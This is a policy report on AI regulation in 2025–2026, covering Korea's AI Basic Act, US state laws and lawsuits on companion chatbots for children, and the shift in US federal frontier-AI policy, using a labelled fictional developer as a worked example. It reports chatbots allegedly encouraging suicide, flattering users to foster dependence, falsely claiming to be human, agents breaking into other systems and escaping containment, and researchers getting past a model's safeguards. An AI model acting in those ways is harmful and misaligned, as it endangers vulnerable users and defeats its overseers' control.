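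Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold in September 2025, although the government expected some to do so soon. On the day the act took effect, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the test would cover only a very limited set of advanced models. Some models have probably crossed the threshold since. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had complied with California's law, which suggests that it had at least one model above 10^26 operations. Such a model would still have to meet the decree's other two conditions to be covered.

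If any models qualify, the first are likely to be American or Chinese. This weakens Article 32 as evidence against the claim of uniform loosening, because a government gives up little competitive advantage by regulating models that its own companies do not yet make. However, Korea wants its companies to make such models, and the duties would then apply to those companies too.

The duties fall on the company that trained the model, but another company can take them on by substantially changing the model. Suppose Norvane, the fictional American developer, licenses a qualifying model to a Korean hospital group. If the group fine-tunes the model in a way that changes its risks, the group may become responsible for the safety measures.

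Foreign companies without an address or office in Korea may also have to appoint a local representative. This gives the ministry a local contact for developers based in cities such as San Francisco or Hangzhou.

### High-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, which resembles the EU's category of high-risk systems. The act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions, police use of biometric data, and the assessment of schoolchildren. To qualify as high-impact, a system must also be able to significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

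Before launching a product, a company must decide whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must manage the risks, have a plan to protect users, let humans supervise and intervene, and keep records of its precautions. It must also give a "meaningful explanation" of the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, according to Cooley (2026). Companies only have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

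The EU has postponed its comparable rules for hiring and credit until December 2027, so Korea is almost two years ahead on paper. But the Korean government said in January 2026 that no domestic service counted as high-impact. Asia News Network explained that the category covers fully automated systems and that the most autonomous self-driving cars might qualify in future. The act's definition does not require full automation, but under the government's narrower reading, a bank could avoid the high-impact duties by having an employee approve each of the AI's decisions.

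*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed to another gap at a seminar in November. The act regulates companies that "provide" AI. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then not tell applicants that an AI had assessed them, which would make the result hard for them to challenge. Kang did not say the bank would be right, but wanted the law to rule out the argument.

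### Notices and labels

Article 31 has the widest reach of the three sets of duties because it covers ordinary products built on generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. They must also label generative AI output, with a clear notice for sounds, images and videos that people could mistake for real ones. For works of art, the notice may take a form that does not spoil the display, according to Chambers.

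The ministry's guidelines allow either a visible label or an invisible one that software can read. A company that chooses the invisible kind must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. In *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 조 (2026) reported some companies' objection that this removes most of the advantage of an invisible label.

### Fines, orders and the grace period

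According to IAPP, only three violations can lead to a fine: failing to tell users that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that a company could also be fined for not labelling AI-generated content. On IAPP's reading, the company could be fined for this only if it ignored an order to add the label.

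The safety duties work the same way. If Norvane skipped the risk assessment for a model covered by Article 32, the minister could investigate and order it to do one. Norvane would risk a fine only if it refused. The maximum fine, $20,400, is less than 0.003% of its $800 million annual revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, about fifty times as much.

The orders are potentially more serious than the fines. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the minister can suspend an activity as well as demand corrections. Suspending a popular service would cost a company far more than the fine, but the fine for ignoring the order is also capped at 30 million won.

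The ministry has promised to impose no fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases of serious harm. Cooley describes a one-year grace period for fines, while the Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that it also covers investigations. The grace period is ministry policy, and the act still contains both powers, in Articles 40 and 43. In a case of serious harm, the minister could still order a company to stop, but the order would have little force if the company knew that no fine would follow.

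Start-ups had a large part in softening the Act's enforcement. Article 40 allows officials to inspect a company's premises after a mere complaint, and critics feared that competitors would file false ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (February 2025). The article also included a call for a grace period of two or three years. In September the ministry presented a draft decree based on "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before any fines (Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). In October a ruling-party member argued in parliament that the investigations and fines could hold back the industry. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that start-ups felt significant pressure and that he was considering a grace period for investigations too.

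### The first year

The ministry had no fines to impose this year and instead answered questions about the law. By late September, its support desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about notices and labels and 117 about whether a product was high-impact. The ministry is now revising its guideline on high-impact AI, which it hopes to finish in January 2027 and has promised by the middle of that year (서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026)).

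Companies and civil society have criticised the act for opposite reasons. When the government published the draft decree in November 2025, some critics called AI "effectively unregulated" and others called the rules "detrimental to competitiveness" (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea*). A year later, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes. It complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI offered to customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*), whereas Kang worried that companies would treat such AI as exempt. They could both be right about the wording, since an unclear law can deter cautious companies and still give careless ones an excuse not to comply.

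American pressure is easiest to trace to industry. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) submitted comments on the draft decree, and *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised the act's broad definitions, labelling duty and compute threshold as too blunt. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, only advises American companies to check that they comply before launching in Korea. The guide is not evidence that the US government tried to have the law repealed, though officials could have objected privately.

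Parliament has not settled on a direction either. Members introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Among them were these proposals:

- The state could designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- Companies would have to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.
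- AI that assigns work or manages employees would count as high-impact.
- Simple edits, such as AI colour correction, would no longer need a label.

The first three would tighten the act, and the last would loosen it. The amendments that have taken effect, on 21 July, mainly promote AI. They cover public procurement, funding for start-ups, research institutes and support for vulnerable groups (MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026)). In November the national AI strategy committee decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the act does not cover and which will get a separate law.

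The government's spending also favours speed. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won (about $4 billion) on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, but less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Data centres and chips cost far more than inspectors, so the gap exaggerates the difference in priorities. The safety budget is still small for a country that wants to supervise the world's most advanced models.

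### A stricter law with a narrower decree

On paper, the act tightens Korea's AI rules. Korea had no general AI law before, and the act's duties are binding, extend to companies that train the leading models, and took effect on time. Korea adopted and kept these rules even though it wants to overtake its rivals, which contradicts the claim that AI rules have loosened everywhere.

The way the ministry applied the act fits the more modest claim that rules would be stricter without competition. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that the ministry first favoured a law modelled on the EU's because it wanted to pass something quickly, extend its authority to AI, and satisfy activist groups and progressive lawmakers. It later narrowed the act through the decree and guidelines instead of asking parliament to amend it. Park attributes this partly to the worldwide shift to lighter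 regulation and Korea's ambition to be a top-three AI power.

Park's main example is that the act was designed to protect "affected persons", such as job applicants, but the ministry's rules shifted the focus to "users", such as an employer who buys a hiring tool. Developers therefore have to protect businesses that often control how the AI works in practice, while applicants get less attention.

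This is one scholar's interpretation, and complaints from start-ups could explain much of the softening. But Bae has since cited the race himself. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, he answered that slowing down has different consequences for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). He also said that AI needs brakes that work. He made these remarks months after the decree, so they are better evidence of the government's current thinking than of why the ministry narrowed the rules.

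In practice, the act has only partly tightened the rules so far. Companies have had to tell users about AI and label its output, but the heavier duties have applied to few of them and no company has been at risk of a fine. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. That year ends on 22 January 2027, but the ministry can extend the grace period without asking parliament, and it is unclear whether it will. If the new guideline on high-impact AI is late, companies will have a good argument for more time.

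## What have governments done about chatbots used by children?

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant. Nine states have sued OpenAI over harm to users, many of them children. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young people. Regulators in Australia and Italy have also acted. These measures have wide support in both American parties, but most require little of a company racing to build the most capable model.

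### The deaths behind the issue

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his life. Other families also sued. By August 2026 companies had settled five wrongful-death cases over companion chatbots, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The settlements do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

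On 25 August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent a letter telling Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies to stop harming children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). The letter followed the disclosure of internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistant to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight.

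Older people are also at risk. In February 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the FTC to examine how companion chatbots affect them (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). The senators described a man weakened by a stroke whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet.

### The FTC's study

On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for studies that, in the FTC's words, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the FTC can use the answers to decide whom to investigate later.

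The agency asked how the companies make money from the time people spend with chatbots, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents, how they enforce their age limits and what they do with personal information from the conversations.

The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders. All three were Republicans, so the vote doesn't show that the parties agreed. One of them, Melissa Holyoak, had pushed for the study after reports that companies' own employees might have warned that young users lacked protection. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC had to consider the effects on children while making sure the United States remained a global leader in AI.

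DLA Piper (2025) warned that the FTC often needs years to collect the answers for a study of this kind, write a report and approve it for publication. The agency ordered social media and video companies to hand over information in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

The FTC's chatbot report was still "forthcoming" in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Ferguson told Miller and Swift that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that relied on anecdotes and prominent incidents, and that it would inform the agency's enforcement. But he signalled that the FTC would be cautious at first. By early December there was no sign of a report or of a case based on the study.

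The FTC has opened a separate investigation that could lead to penalties. At the end of September it confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026)). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about recent safety incidents. Nothing public connects this investigation to the chatbot study, and Anthropic was not among the seven companies that had to answer the 2025 orders.

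### California's SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, before the suit against OpenAI made national news. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can discuss only the game. It has no threshold for revenue or training compute, so a start-up with three employees has the same duties as Google. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can be covered even if its maker does not advertise it as a companion.

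Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, launches a companion app in California. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, Norvane must clearly tell users that they are talking to AI. Norvane may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and Norvane must publish it on its website. Norvane must also warn people that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

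Norvane has three more duties towards users it knows are under 18:

- It must tell them that they are talking to AI, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a human.
- At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

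From July 2027, Norvane must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Norvane must disclose how many times the app referred users to a crisis service and describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The report may not include information that identifies users.

The word "knows" weakens SB 243. The law does not require Norvane to check anyone's age, so a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth may get only the protections that adults get. A company that avoids learning its users' ages could have lighter duties than one that asks.

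SB 243 has stronger enforcement than SB 53, under which only the attorney general can seek penalties. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. Mills notes that they can do so without waiting for a regulator to act. If 10,000 teenagers could each prove an injury from one violation, Norvane would owe at least $10 million, ten times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Injury may be hard to prove, though, because a missed reminder rarely causes harm that a court can measure.

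Legislators also cut provisions from SB 243 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. It would also have required companies to track how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, withdrew its support after the late amendments.

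### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day he signed SB 243. Her bill would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or engaging in sexual conversation.

SB 243 lets a company offer its chatbot to a 12-year-old if it takes the listed precautions, whereas AB 1064 would have required the company to first be confident that the chatbot could not foreseeably do any of these things. Few developers could honestly have promised that, because language models produce varied and sometimes unexpected answers.

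Newsom objected that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using the products. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely because it would be everywhere in their adult lives. The technology industry had campaigned hard against the bill, but Newsom's stated reason could still be sincere, since the bill would probably have kept most general-purpose chatbots away from minors. He did not argue that protecting children would help China.

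The veto moved the dispute to ballot measures, which let Californians pass laws by popular vote. Common Sense Media proposed one, and OpenAI proposed a weaker one. In January 2026 they agreed on a joint text with age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. OpenAI thus backed audits for children's products three months after California enacted a frontier AI law that required no audits. But a ballot proposal creates no legal duties, and in August Mills still named SB 243 as the California law that companion platforms had to take into account.

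### New York, other states and Congress

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, almost two months before California's. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature had included it in the state budget. It protects adults as well as children. Companies must tell every user that the companion is not human at the start of each conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

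Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. If Norvane ignored the law for a year, the maximum penalty would be about $5.5 million, or 0.7% of its revenue. The law has no special rules for minors and does not cover sexual content. But because it protects users of all ages, a company can't escape it by not knowing a user's age.

Many other states have taken up the subject. Mills lists Connecticut's SB 5 alongside the California and New York laws. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Most bills in American legislatures fail, so this figure indicates political interest rather than the number of laws enacted.

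Ambrose, of the think tank ITIF, thinks many of the bills copy methods that have already failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. A patchwork of state laws could also complicate compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. SB 243 is fairly close to that approach, while AB 1064 would have been closer to the bans Ambrose criticises.

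In Congress, the best-known bill is the GUARD Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would instead allow minors to use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. In June 2026, lawmakers were still debating what a federal law on companion chatbots should contain.

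### Florida and eight other states sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). The state's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. He also sued chief executive Sam Altman personally. According to the Miami Herald, Uthmeier wants up to billions of dollars in damages and a court order to change how ChatGPT treats young users.

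Florida had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. Each state filed in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

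The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They say that ChatGPT helped people plan violence, failed to discourage suicide, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also say that OpenAI made its models flatter users and display emotion so that users would come to depend on them. The reassurances they call misleading include the age ratings for OpenAI's app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

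Several states accuse OpenAI of collecting minors' data without proper consent and doing too little to find out who is a minor. Arizona says in its complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The states rely mostly on consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from deceiving customers. To win a deception claim, a state mainly has to show that OpenAI misrepresented its product. This helps the states avoid the hardest issue in the families' cases, which is whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, and the actual harm will matter more for that claim.

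The states suing OpenAI are following a strategy that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million. That month Meta also agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state. The eight suits against OpenAI are a much smaller effort than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined. But 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI, so more suits may follow.

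The states want financial penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They are also asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). This request follows from a part of the complaints that has little to do with children. That part concerns AI agents' break-ins to other organisations' systems, including the attack on Hugging Face, over which California sued a month later. Iowa made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count, and Idaho warned in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

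OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those of many other AI products. It pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and sex. It also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who were harmed were in crisis before they opened the app.

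The new version could help OpenAI, because all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current ChatGPT was less dangerous. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that some protections did not work as intended. Fortune reported that the group urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

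### Actions in other countries

Italy acted before any American state. Its data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in February 2023, partly because of risks to minors. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the app, €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification. The authority applied the EU's general data protection law, which predates the current AI boom.

Australia has gone further than the FTC by imposing duties on chatbot companies as well as demanding information. In October 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. They had to explain how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, or risk fines of up to A$825,000 a day. Since March 2026, industry codes that the regulator can enforce have also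 required chatbot companies to keep such content from minors, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The EU acted more narrowly, with two bans on abusive AI images.

### Does child protection test the claim?

Only some of these actions are tightenings:

| Action | New duty or existing law? | Stage reached |
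|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | New duty | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | New duty | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia's codes | New duty | In force since March 2026 |
| FTC study | Demand for information | Report still forthcoming in June 2026 |
| Nine state suits against OpenAI | Existing law | Filed in June and October 2026 |
| Italy's fine on Replika | Existing law | Imposed in 2025 |

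The three new sets of duties contradict the claim that competition loosens AI safety rules everywhere. California imposed binding duties on leading developers' products and has kept those duties in place. Republican officials, too, have sued a leading developer.

People who believe in the race can argue that governments loosen only the rules they expect to slow them down, and SB 243 fits that view. They see the race as being about capability, and the law does not affect how a company trains a model, how much computing power it uses or when it releases the result. Adding a reminder to an app costs almost nothing. OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a typical teenager would never see the three-hour notice, though the rule is meant for heavy users. President Trump's order against state AI laws, which cites the race, also fits this view because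 it made an exception for child safety.

Child protection can be expensive for some companies. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed high costs, along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). Oregon and a bipartisan group of states then asked for protections for children in the bankruptcy case (Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). The bankruptcy is weak evidence of what the rules cost OpenAI or Google, because Character Technologies made its money from entertainment chatbots and wasn't competing to build the most capable models. The filing also doesn't separate the cost of regulation from the cost of lawsuits or of running the service.

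If the rivalry makes rules weaker, frontier AI laws should fare worse than laws on children's chatbots. California offers a rough comparison, since Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier AI, and SB 243, on chatbots, within two weeks of each other. SB 243 gives injured people the right to sue and covers companies of every size, which fits the prediction. But it lost important provisions before it passed, and Newsom vetoed the stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, as he had vetoed the frontier bill SB 1047 a year earlier. If industry lobbying and worries about overreach can weaken bills on children's chatbots, they could also have weakened the frontier bills without competition from China.

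The broad support for these measures is also easy to explain without geopolitical competition. Parents vote, the victims' families testified in person, and few politicians want to defend a chatbot that flirts with eight-year-olds. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, the race she described was between companies "to be the first or the biggest", and she objected to their using children as "lab rats" in it (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

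The request to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models is much harder to reconcile with the belief that international competition determines AI policy. A company that could not use its models to develop better ones might fall behind its rivals, including those in China. Officials who feared that above all would be unlikely to make such a request, yet most of those who did are Republicans, like the president. It is still only a request, and a court may well decide that consumer protection law does not allow such an order.

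## Which safety rules did the US federal government drop, and which did it keep or add?

The US federal government dropped its main binding duty on frontier developers on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order had required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the government. By early December 2026, no general duty had replaced this requirement. The government kept testing models with their developers' consent and extended the tests to more companies. In June 2026 it also went further than any state had, when its use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

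### What Biden's order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only if an existing law gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had to make developers of the most powerful models report on:

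- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the dangers.

Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order did not set a safety standard or prohibit the release of a model that did badly on the tests.

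The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Neither state's law has a separate threshold for such models. Owners of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

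The fictional developer Norvane would have had to tell the Commerce Department about its 2027 training run while still planning it, but California's law requires no advance notice.

### How much was lost

The reporting duty had already taken effect, at least in part. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. Two related rules were proposed but never finalized. One would have made the reports quarterly, and the other would have required cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

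Few companies probably had much to report at first. In 2023, CIO Dive quoted a senior official who believed that no model then on the market would meet the compute threshold. The law firm Covington (2023) also thought the requirements might not affect most AI systems. But Biden's officials were looking ahead to the next generation of models, so the repeal mattered more as developers trained larger ones.

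If the order had been in force when Hugging Face was attacked, it would probably have entitled the Commerce Department to the results of OpenAI's hacking tests. It would not have required the company to contain its agents or to report their escape by a deadline.

The repeal left the Defense Production Act itself untouched. Trump or a later president could therefore try to restore the reports without asking Congress.

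### The repeal and the action plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* list it among several Biden orders and other actions revoked that day. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made many Americans take Chinese AI seriously, on the same day as the repeal, so alarm over R1 cannot have caused it.

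Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. It does not name China. Its stated aim was to maintain American leadership, which would require AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In his later order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

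These documents support two explanations for the repeal. Trump and his party believed that safety duties would slow American developers, which is how competition is expected to loosen rules. They also disliked the order for partisan reasons unrelated to China, and would probably have repealed it for those reasons alone.

The race was more prominent in the action plan, "Winning the AI Race", which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Skadden (2025), a law firm, described the plan's main tools as deregulation, construction permits, government purchasing and export controls. The plan also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to understand and control AI. The main federal duty on frontier developers had already ended by then, so the plan changed the tone of federal policy more than developers' legal duties.

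### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign rivals' systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

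CAISI stayed within NIST and continued many of the institute's core functions, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute had relied on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. It never had the power to demand access to a model, so renaming it did not end any binding duty.

Testing then expanded. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the action plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

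The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in the government's focus from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. It also notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public access to the test results.

### The Take It Down Act

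Congress did add one binding rule, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Senator Ted Cruz, who warned against imposing European-style regulations on AI developers, was one of the Take It Down Act's two main sponsors in the Senate. The positions are compatible because the act regulates people who publish intimate images and the platforms that host them, not the developers of image generators. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes also covers companies that supply the generators.

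### The order that Trump would not sign

The White House had to reconsider in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos models could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Officials drafted an order under which developers could let the government examine such models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event.

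Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. He gave the race as his reason for rejecting the draft, which is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakened a federal safety measure. Lobbying probably contributed too, since CIO Dive reported that technology executives and some of his advisers had complained that 90 days was too long. The draft he rejected was voluntary rather than binding.

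He signed a narrower version, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers and the government can choose these partners together.

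If Norvane trained a model of this kind, taking part in any of this would be voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Its firm deadlines apply to federal agencies, which had to improve their own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days later the government took a much stricter approach. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, and their report reached the government.

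On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

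The letter also stretched existing law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies three times that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the letter in court.

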